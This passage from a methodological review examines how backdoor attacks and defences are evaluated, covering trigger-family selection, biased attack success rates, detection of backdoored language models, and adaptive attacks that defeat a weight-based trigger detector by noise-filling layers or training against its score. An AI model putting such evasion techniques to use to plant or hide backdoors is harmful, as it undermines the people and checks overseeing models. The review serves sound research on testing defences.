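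The 10.1% is also odd. Feng and colleagues define ASR to exclude images of the target class, so a good classifier that ignores the trigger should score close to zero. A score of almost exactly one in ten suggests that they included those images. Excluding them would barely change the 97.1%, but it would lower the 75.0% to about 72%.

### Rejected members

The screening raised the average for random members from 75.0% to 93.5%. It used a surrogate model rather than the victim's scores, so it isn't post hoc selection, and a real attacker could do the same. But the 93.5% applies only to the triggers that passed, and Feng and colleagues don't say how many they rejected.

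Suppose researchers draw 100 candidate triggers with an average attack success rate (ASR) of 75.0% and keep 40 that average 93.5%. The 60 rejected triggers would average about 63%. If they had kept only 10 with the same 93.5% average, the other 90 would average about 73%. They would report 93.5% either way, but an attacker would have four times as many usable triggers in the first case. Papers should therefore report the number of candidates and the number rejected next to the family average, and ideally the ASR of the rejected triggers too.

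Screening on the victim's own scores would be post hoc selection, and it would make the family average high by construction.

### When to fix the family

Feng and colleagues built their trigger families entirely on surrogate models, which protects against this kind of screening. They don't say whether they fixed the families before training the victims, how many triggers each family had or how many victims they trained for each result.

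The attack doesn't require choosing the family before training, because in their scenario the attacker uses it only after the model is in service. A family built after training would give an equally fair result if the victim's scores didn't influence it. But readers can't check that, and in the opacity study dropping one test opacity was enough to change the winner. Fixing the family before training, along with the rest of the plan, removes this doubt.

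For an opacity family, the record could specify one square patch at ten equally weighted opacities from 0.1 to 1.0 and list the opacities used in training. It should name the main summary, such as the average over new members, and state that the experimenter will also report the worst member and the spread. If the family has too many members to test, the record should give the sampling program, its random seed and the number of draws. If the experimenter plans to screen candidates, it should also specify the surrogate model and the rejection threshold.

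### Families for rival attacks

Comparing attacks on new triggers requires a family of triggers for each attack, and someone has to decide which families are fair. Feng and colleagues trained each rival attack with its usual trigger, then tested it on a new family they had built themselves "under the same transformation set and perceptual budget", meaning the same kinds of change and the same limit on how visible the changes could be. Most rivals scored well with their usual trigger, but their scores fell more than *Lilith*'s on the new family.

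The shared limits are a strength, since nobody could make a rival look bad simply by changing its trigger more. But they don't make the families equally suitable. *Lilith*'s family contains triggers selected because their effect on a surrogate model resembles that of its training trigger. Feng and colleagues don't say whether they selected the rivals' triggers the same way. If they didn't, part of *Lilith*'s lead comes from the selection, which raised its family average by about 18 to 22 points compared with unscreened random members. The fair comparison would then be with *Lilith*'s unscreened score of 75.0%.

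The results of Lin and colleagues suggest how much a different family could help a rival attack. WaNet, one of the attacks in the *Lilith* comparison, uses a slight warping of the whole image as its trigger. Lin and colleagues trained WaNet models at nine warping strengths and tested each model at all nine. The model trained at strength 0.6 had an ASR of 94.1% at that strength and averaged 95.3% over the other eight, so its gap is zero. The model trained at the highest strength, 2.0, had an ASR of 99.8% at that strength but averaged only 65.3% over the other eight, a gap of about 34 points.

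These experiments show that WaNet can appear to generalise very well or poorly, depending on which warping strength the experimenter plants and which strengths make up the family. We can't conclude from them that WaNet would match *Lilith* in a direct comparison, because they poisoned more of the data than *Lilith* does by default, and stronger warping is a milder change than some that a new family might include.

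Some competing attacks don't fit the comparison because they create a different trigger for every image, so their training data already contains many patterns. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and say they took it into account when interpreting the results. Reporting such attacks separately would be clearer, because their family average partly measures triggers of a kind the victim model has already learned.

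A fairer comparison would use two tests. The first would test all attacks on trigger families drawn by the same rule, with no screening. The second would test each attack on a family designed for it, with the same visibility limit, number of candidates and screening effort for every attack. The inventors of the rival attacks, or someone else with no stake in the new one, should propose those families before anyone trains the victim models. Leading in both tests is much stronger evidence that an attack's backdoor generalises than leading only in the second, which may be due to better-chosen triggers.

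## When the authors of a defence choose the triggers

People who invent a defence look better when they test it on triggers it can stop. If they choose the triggers, the reported attack success rate (ASR) is likely to be too low, whereas it is likely to be too high when the inventors of an attack choose triggers that work well.

Reporting the trigger that most favours a defence lowers the published ASR by as much as reporting the trigger that most favours an attack raises it. Suppose the ten triggers in the earlier example have a mean ASR of 60% after a defence is applied, with a total spread of 10 points. The expected published ASR is 75.4% if the attack's inventors report the highest of the ten results, and 44.6% if the defence's inventors report the lowest. The two papers would differ by about 31 points on the same attack and defence. If each group then tested its chosen trigger on fresh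 victims, the expected results would be 65.5% and 54.5%, still 11 points apart.

The remaining gap comes from lasting differences between triggers. It may arise even if the inventors did not search for a trigger that suits their defence. Someone who designs a defence around small visible patches will naturally test it on them, and recording that choice in advance does not make the test any harder. Measuring how much the result depends on the choice requires testing the defence on other triggers.

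### What the inventors of 183 defences tested

For *SoK*, Abad and colleagues recorded how each of 183 defence papers tested its method. All but two appeared at nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025.

The most common attacks were BadNets and Blended, which mixes a pattern into the whole picture. Both date from 2017, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021. Most tests used visible triggers and changed the labels of the poisoned images. Only 9 of the 183 papers measured how hard the attack was to notice. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tries to get around it. The share was about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences.

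The datasets were mostly easy. According to the review's introduction, 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but its conclusion gives the same figure for defences tested only on those two. The first is more plausible, since most papers used three datasets. About 20% of papers used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

These counts do not show that anyone hid an unfavourable result. Old attacks make papers easier to compare, small datasets take little compute to train on, and a defence that fails against BadNets is of little use. But BadNets had been public for eight years by 2025, so anyone designing a defence that year could keep adjusting it until it stopped the attack. Success against BadNets is therefore weak evidence that a defence would stop an attack its designers had never seen.

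### The same attack against different defences

Abad and colleagues also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, of which 2,798 finished successfully. They tested 16 defences against five attacks, on four network designs and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K), with poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%.

On CIFAR-100, the defences NAD and PDB cut the ASR of simple triggers such as the BadNets patch to 1% or less and kept clean accuracy at 60 to 70%. After another defence, compatibility clustering, BadNets still had an ASR of 93.8%. A paper that tested only one defence could therefore make BadNets look either harmless or almost unstoppable.

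Changing the attack can have an equally large effect. *Narcissus*, which leaves labels unchanged, got past most of the defences on CIFAR-100. AIBD and Metasift stopped it but reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. The best compromise was Trap and Replace, which left an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%. On MNIST, the choice between BadNets, Blended and the image-warping attack WaNet made little difference. NAD and PDB reduced the ASR of all three to about 10 to 18%. Someone who tests only on MNIST could conclude that a defence works on any trigger.

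The ranking of defences also depended on the dataset. Metasift was nearly useless on CIFAR-100 because it ruined the classifier, but it was the only defence that worked on ImageNet-1K. There, it reduced the ASR of the same three attacks to at most 0.7%, with a clean accuracy of about 71%.

Researchers who propose a defence can also choose the poisoning rate. The table shows results on CIFAR-100 after each defence, averaged over attacks and network architectures.

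| Defence | ASR at 0.5% poisoning | ASR at 20% poisoning | Clean accuracy at the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap and Replace | 26.7% | 17.5% | 55.2%, 48.4% |
| NAD | 32.0% | 25.0% | 65.1%, 62.1% |
| Spectral Signatures | 41.4% | 95.3% | 53.6%, 46.5% |
| Scale-Up | 48.6% | 84.3% | 62.2%, 55.5% |

NAD leads Spectral Signatures by 9 points at the low rate and by 70 at the high one. A paper introducing Spectral Signatures would therefore look better if it reported the low rate, and a paper introducing NAD would look better if it reported the high rate.

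*Narcissus* can poison only images of the target class, which make up 1% of CIFAR-100, so the averages at 20% poisoning almost certainly leave it out. Omitting this one difficult attack may be the only reason the defences in the first two rows look better at 20%, so those rows don't show that heavy poisoning is easier to remove.

### Settings tuned on familiar attacks

Most defences have settings, such as a threshold for calling an image suspicious. Abad and colleagues found that developers had usually chosen these settings by experiment and gave no clear method for choosing them in a new situation. If developers tune a threshold on the same triggers they use for the final test, the result is biased even if they report every trigger.

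The review used the default settings in each defence's published code to compare the defences on equal terms. With these settings, the ASR that remained after most defences varied considerably between datasets. Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB were the most consistent, but on ImageNet-1K the first two reduced clean accuracy to almost zero and PDB did not run successfully.

Default settings can also be unfair to a defence, because they may not suit a new dataset. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defences for this reason. Many defences probably perform better than in these tests but worse than their inventors reported. A better test would have users put equal effort into tuning each defence on one set of triggers, then score it on another.

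A defence's results also depend partly on chance. When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defences, although clean accuracy was stable for most. Researchers who run such a defence of their own several times and report only the lowest ASR will overstate its effect, even if they test a single trigger.

### Detectors and the usual training settings

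A defence can also look good because of how the experimenter trained the backdoored models. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, using three programs for detecting backdoored text classifiers. DBS and PICCOLO search for a string that makes a model give the wrong label. The third, a meta-classifier, learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights.

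They planted backdoors in the language model RoBERTa-Base in three ways. The default method poisoned 3% of the training data and stopped training when the ASR reached 70%. Conservative training poisoned 0.5% of the data, used half the default learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and stopped at the same ASR. Aggressive training used the default poisoning rate, five times the default learning rate and 200 passes through the data.

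The table shows the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure. HSOL is a hate speech dataset, and SST-2 is a film review dataset.

| Detector and dataset | Default | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS, HSOL | 90% | 57% | 43% |
| PICCOLO, HSOL | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| Meta-classifier, HSOL | 100% | 82% | 0% |
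| DBS, SST-2 | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| PICCOLO, SST-2 | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Meta-classifier, SST-2 | 50% | 73% | 33% |
| Average | 61% | 48% | 31% |

Conservative and aggressive training each made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations of detector, dataset and trigger. Yan and colleagues explain that conservative training teaches the model the backdoor just well enough for it to work, so even the real trigger gives only a weak signal to a detector that searches for strings. They add that after aggressive training only the exact trigger works, so nearby strings do little to guide the search, and the weights have changed so much that the model no longer resembles the examples used to train the meta-classifier.

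Critics of defences can also choose the most striking example. The paper's opening illustration shows detection rates of 80% for default training and 15% and 7% for the other two kinds of training, which match the figures for a single combination, DBS on HSOL with the sentence-structure trigger. The average fall is smaller, from 61% to 48% or 31%, and in a few cases detection improved. With aggressive training, PICCOLO's detection rate for rare words in film reviews rose from 5% to 93%.

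The type of trigger mattered as much as the training. With default training on film reviews, the meta-classifier caught 5% of the models with a rare-word trigger and 100% of those with a sentence trigger. Its inventors could have reported either figure just by choosing the trigger. Judging by the percentages, each combination of training and trigger was tested on only 15 to 20 models, which makes small differences unreliable but can't explain a gap of 95 points. The table also leaves out false alarms, so a detector that flagged every model would score 100% throughout.

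Yan and colleagues argue that experimenters chose the default settings because they plant effective backdoors quickly. These settings can therefore help detectors even if nobody chose them for that purpose. An attacker who distributes a finished model can accept slow training or a slightly weaker backdoor to avoid detection. An attacker who only contributes data can lower the poisoning rate but can't choose the learning rate or the length of training, so only the first attacker can adjust all three settings to avoid detection.

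### A detection rule frozen before the test

Researchers can prevent some of this bias by freezing their defence before they build the triggers for the final test. Khilar (2026) did this in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* with a method that searches a suspect language model's weights for a trigger without running the model.

The method subtracts the weights of the original model from those of the fine-tuned one. For every token (a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary), it measures how strongly the difference acts on that token. It compares these measurements with those from a few clean fine-tuned models and returns the token that stands out most. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

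Khilar wrote down the whole procedure, including which layers to read and what to count as a success, then applied it with the same thresholds to trigger designs built afterwards and to two model architectures it had never been run on. A result counted as a success only if the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar also trained the models on decoy phrases that shared some of the trigger's wording but had no harmful effect, and counted naming a decoy as a failure.

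The method succeeded on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Results on a third model agreed, but Khilar reported them separately because that model had learned its basic task poorly. Leaving them out of the score can't have inflated it, because they were also favourable and the reason for excluding them was unrelated to detection.

Random guessing would almost never find one trigger token among tens of thousands, let alone 14 times. Khilar had frozen the rule, so later adjustments can't explain the successes either. How well the results generalise to other triggers depends on the number of different trigger designs, not the number of models.

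Suppose a frozen rule succeeds on all eight new designs. If the designs are a random sample, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its success rate is about 69%. A rule that works on 90% of designs would pass all eight tests about 43% of the time, so eight successes can rule out a poor method but can't show that a method almost never fails. Success on fourteen out of fourteen different designs would raise the lower limit to about 81%. But these designs were not a random sample, because Khilar built them while knowing the rule. Freezing a rule does not stop its inventor from building triggers that suit it, but an outside organiser could.

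Khilar did, however, build attacks meant to defeat the method. The method still recovered the trigger in 12 of 14 models when the attacker left the layers it reads unchanged, and in 10 of 12 when the attacker then retrained those layers on clean data as camouflage.

Two other attacks defeated it. In the first, the attacker left more layers untouched than the method reads, then filled them with misleading values, and the method failed on all 16 models. In the eight models where those values were random noise, the ASR stayed at 100%. In the second, the attacker added the method's score to the training objective as a penalty. The method then failed on both models at every penalty strength, again with an ASR of 100% and no loss of clean accuracy.

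The same frozen rule therefore found every ordinary trigger but none of those planted by an attacker who trained against it. A paper that reported only the first result would have been accurate but misleading to anyone worried about a competent attacker. The experiments also used a synthetic task and fairly small models, so even the favourable result may not carry over to large ones.

### A defence that knows the trigger

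Some evaluations give the defence information it would not have when deployed. In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) studied this in federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Each participant sends updates to a server, which combines them, so a malicious participant can plant a backdoor through its updates. In their experiments, the models detect attacks in network traffic, and the trigger makes them classify harmful traffic as harmless.

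Tusar and Sazid examined defences in which the server gives less weight to participants whose updates look unusual compared with a small trusted dataset. They say earlier evaluations, including their own, often leaked information. Experimenters had scaled the data using the test set, taken the trusted dataset from the participants' data or relied on one training run. Most seriously, they had given the defence the attacker's exact trigger.

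Their protocol scales the data using only the training set, keeps the trusted dataset separate from the participants' data, repeats each experiment with six seeds, and includes an attacker who knows the defence. When they tested their own defence, RepGuard, the attack success rate was 49% without knowledge of the trigger and 12% with it. The 49% is imprecise because the standard deviation across its six runs was 28 points, but the difference was statistically significant in a paired test (p = 0.016).

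A defender who already knew the trigger could look for it in incoming traffic. The 12% figure therefore shows what RepGuard could achieve with information its users would not have, and Tusar and Sazid present it only as an upper limit on RepGuard's protection.

RepGuard's inventors also varied the size of the trigger and kept everything else fixed. At size 0.5, the attack success rate was 40% with no defence, 23% with the rival defence FLTrust and 10% with RepGuard. At size 2 and above, it was close to 100% in all three cases. If they had tested only the small trigger, they could have reported that RepGuard stopped three quarters of successful attacks. The inventors of an attack could have tested only a large trigger and reported that RepGuard was useless.

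The extra seeds also changed a conclusion on one dataset. A pilot with three seeds had suggested that a version of RepGuard had a large, significant advantage over FLTrust. With six seeds, their ASRs were 40% and 59%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.20). The difference may still be real, but six runs were too few to show it.

A low ASR doesn't always mean that a defence worked. On another dataset, the undefended model had an ASR of only 33%, while the defended models reached almost 100%. Tusar and Sazid attribute the low figure to a poor classifier. Without the undefended result and a measure of ordinary performance, a reader could mistake a model that had learned little for a secure one.

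The protocol prevents leakage, but the experiments cover only one family of triggers, which add a value to the first few measured features of the traffic. RepGuard might do better or worse against triggers that use other features or combine them differently, and changing the size of the added value gives little evidence either way.
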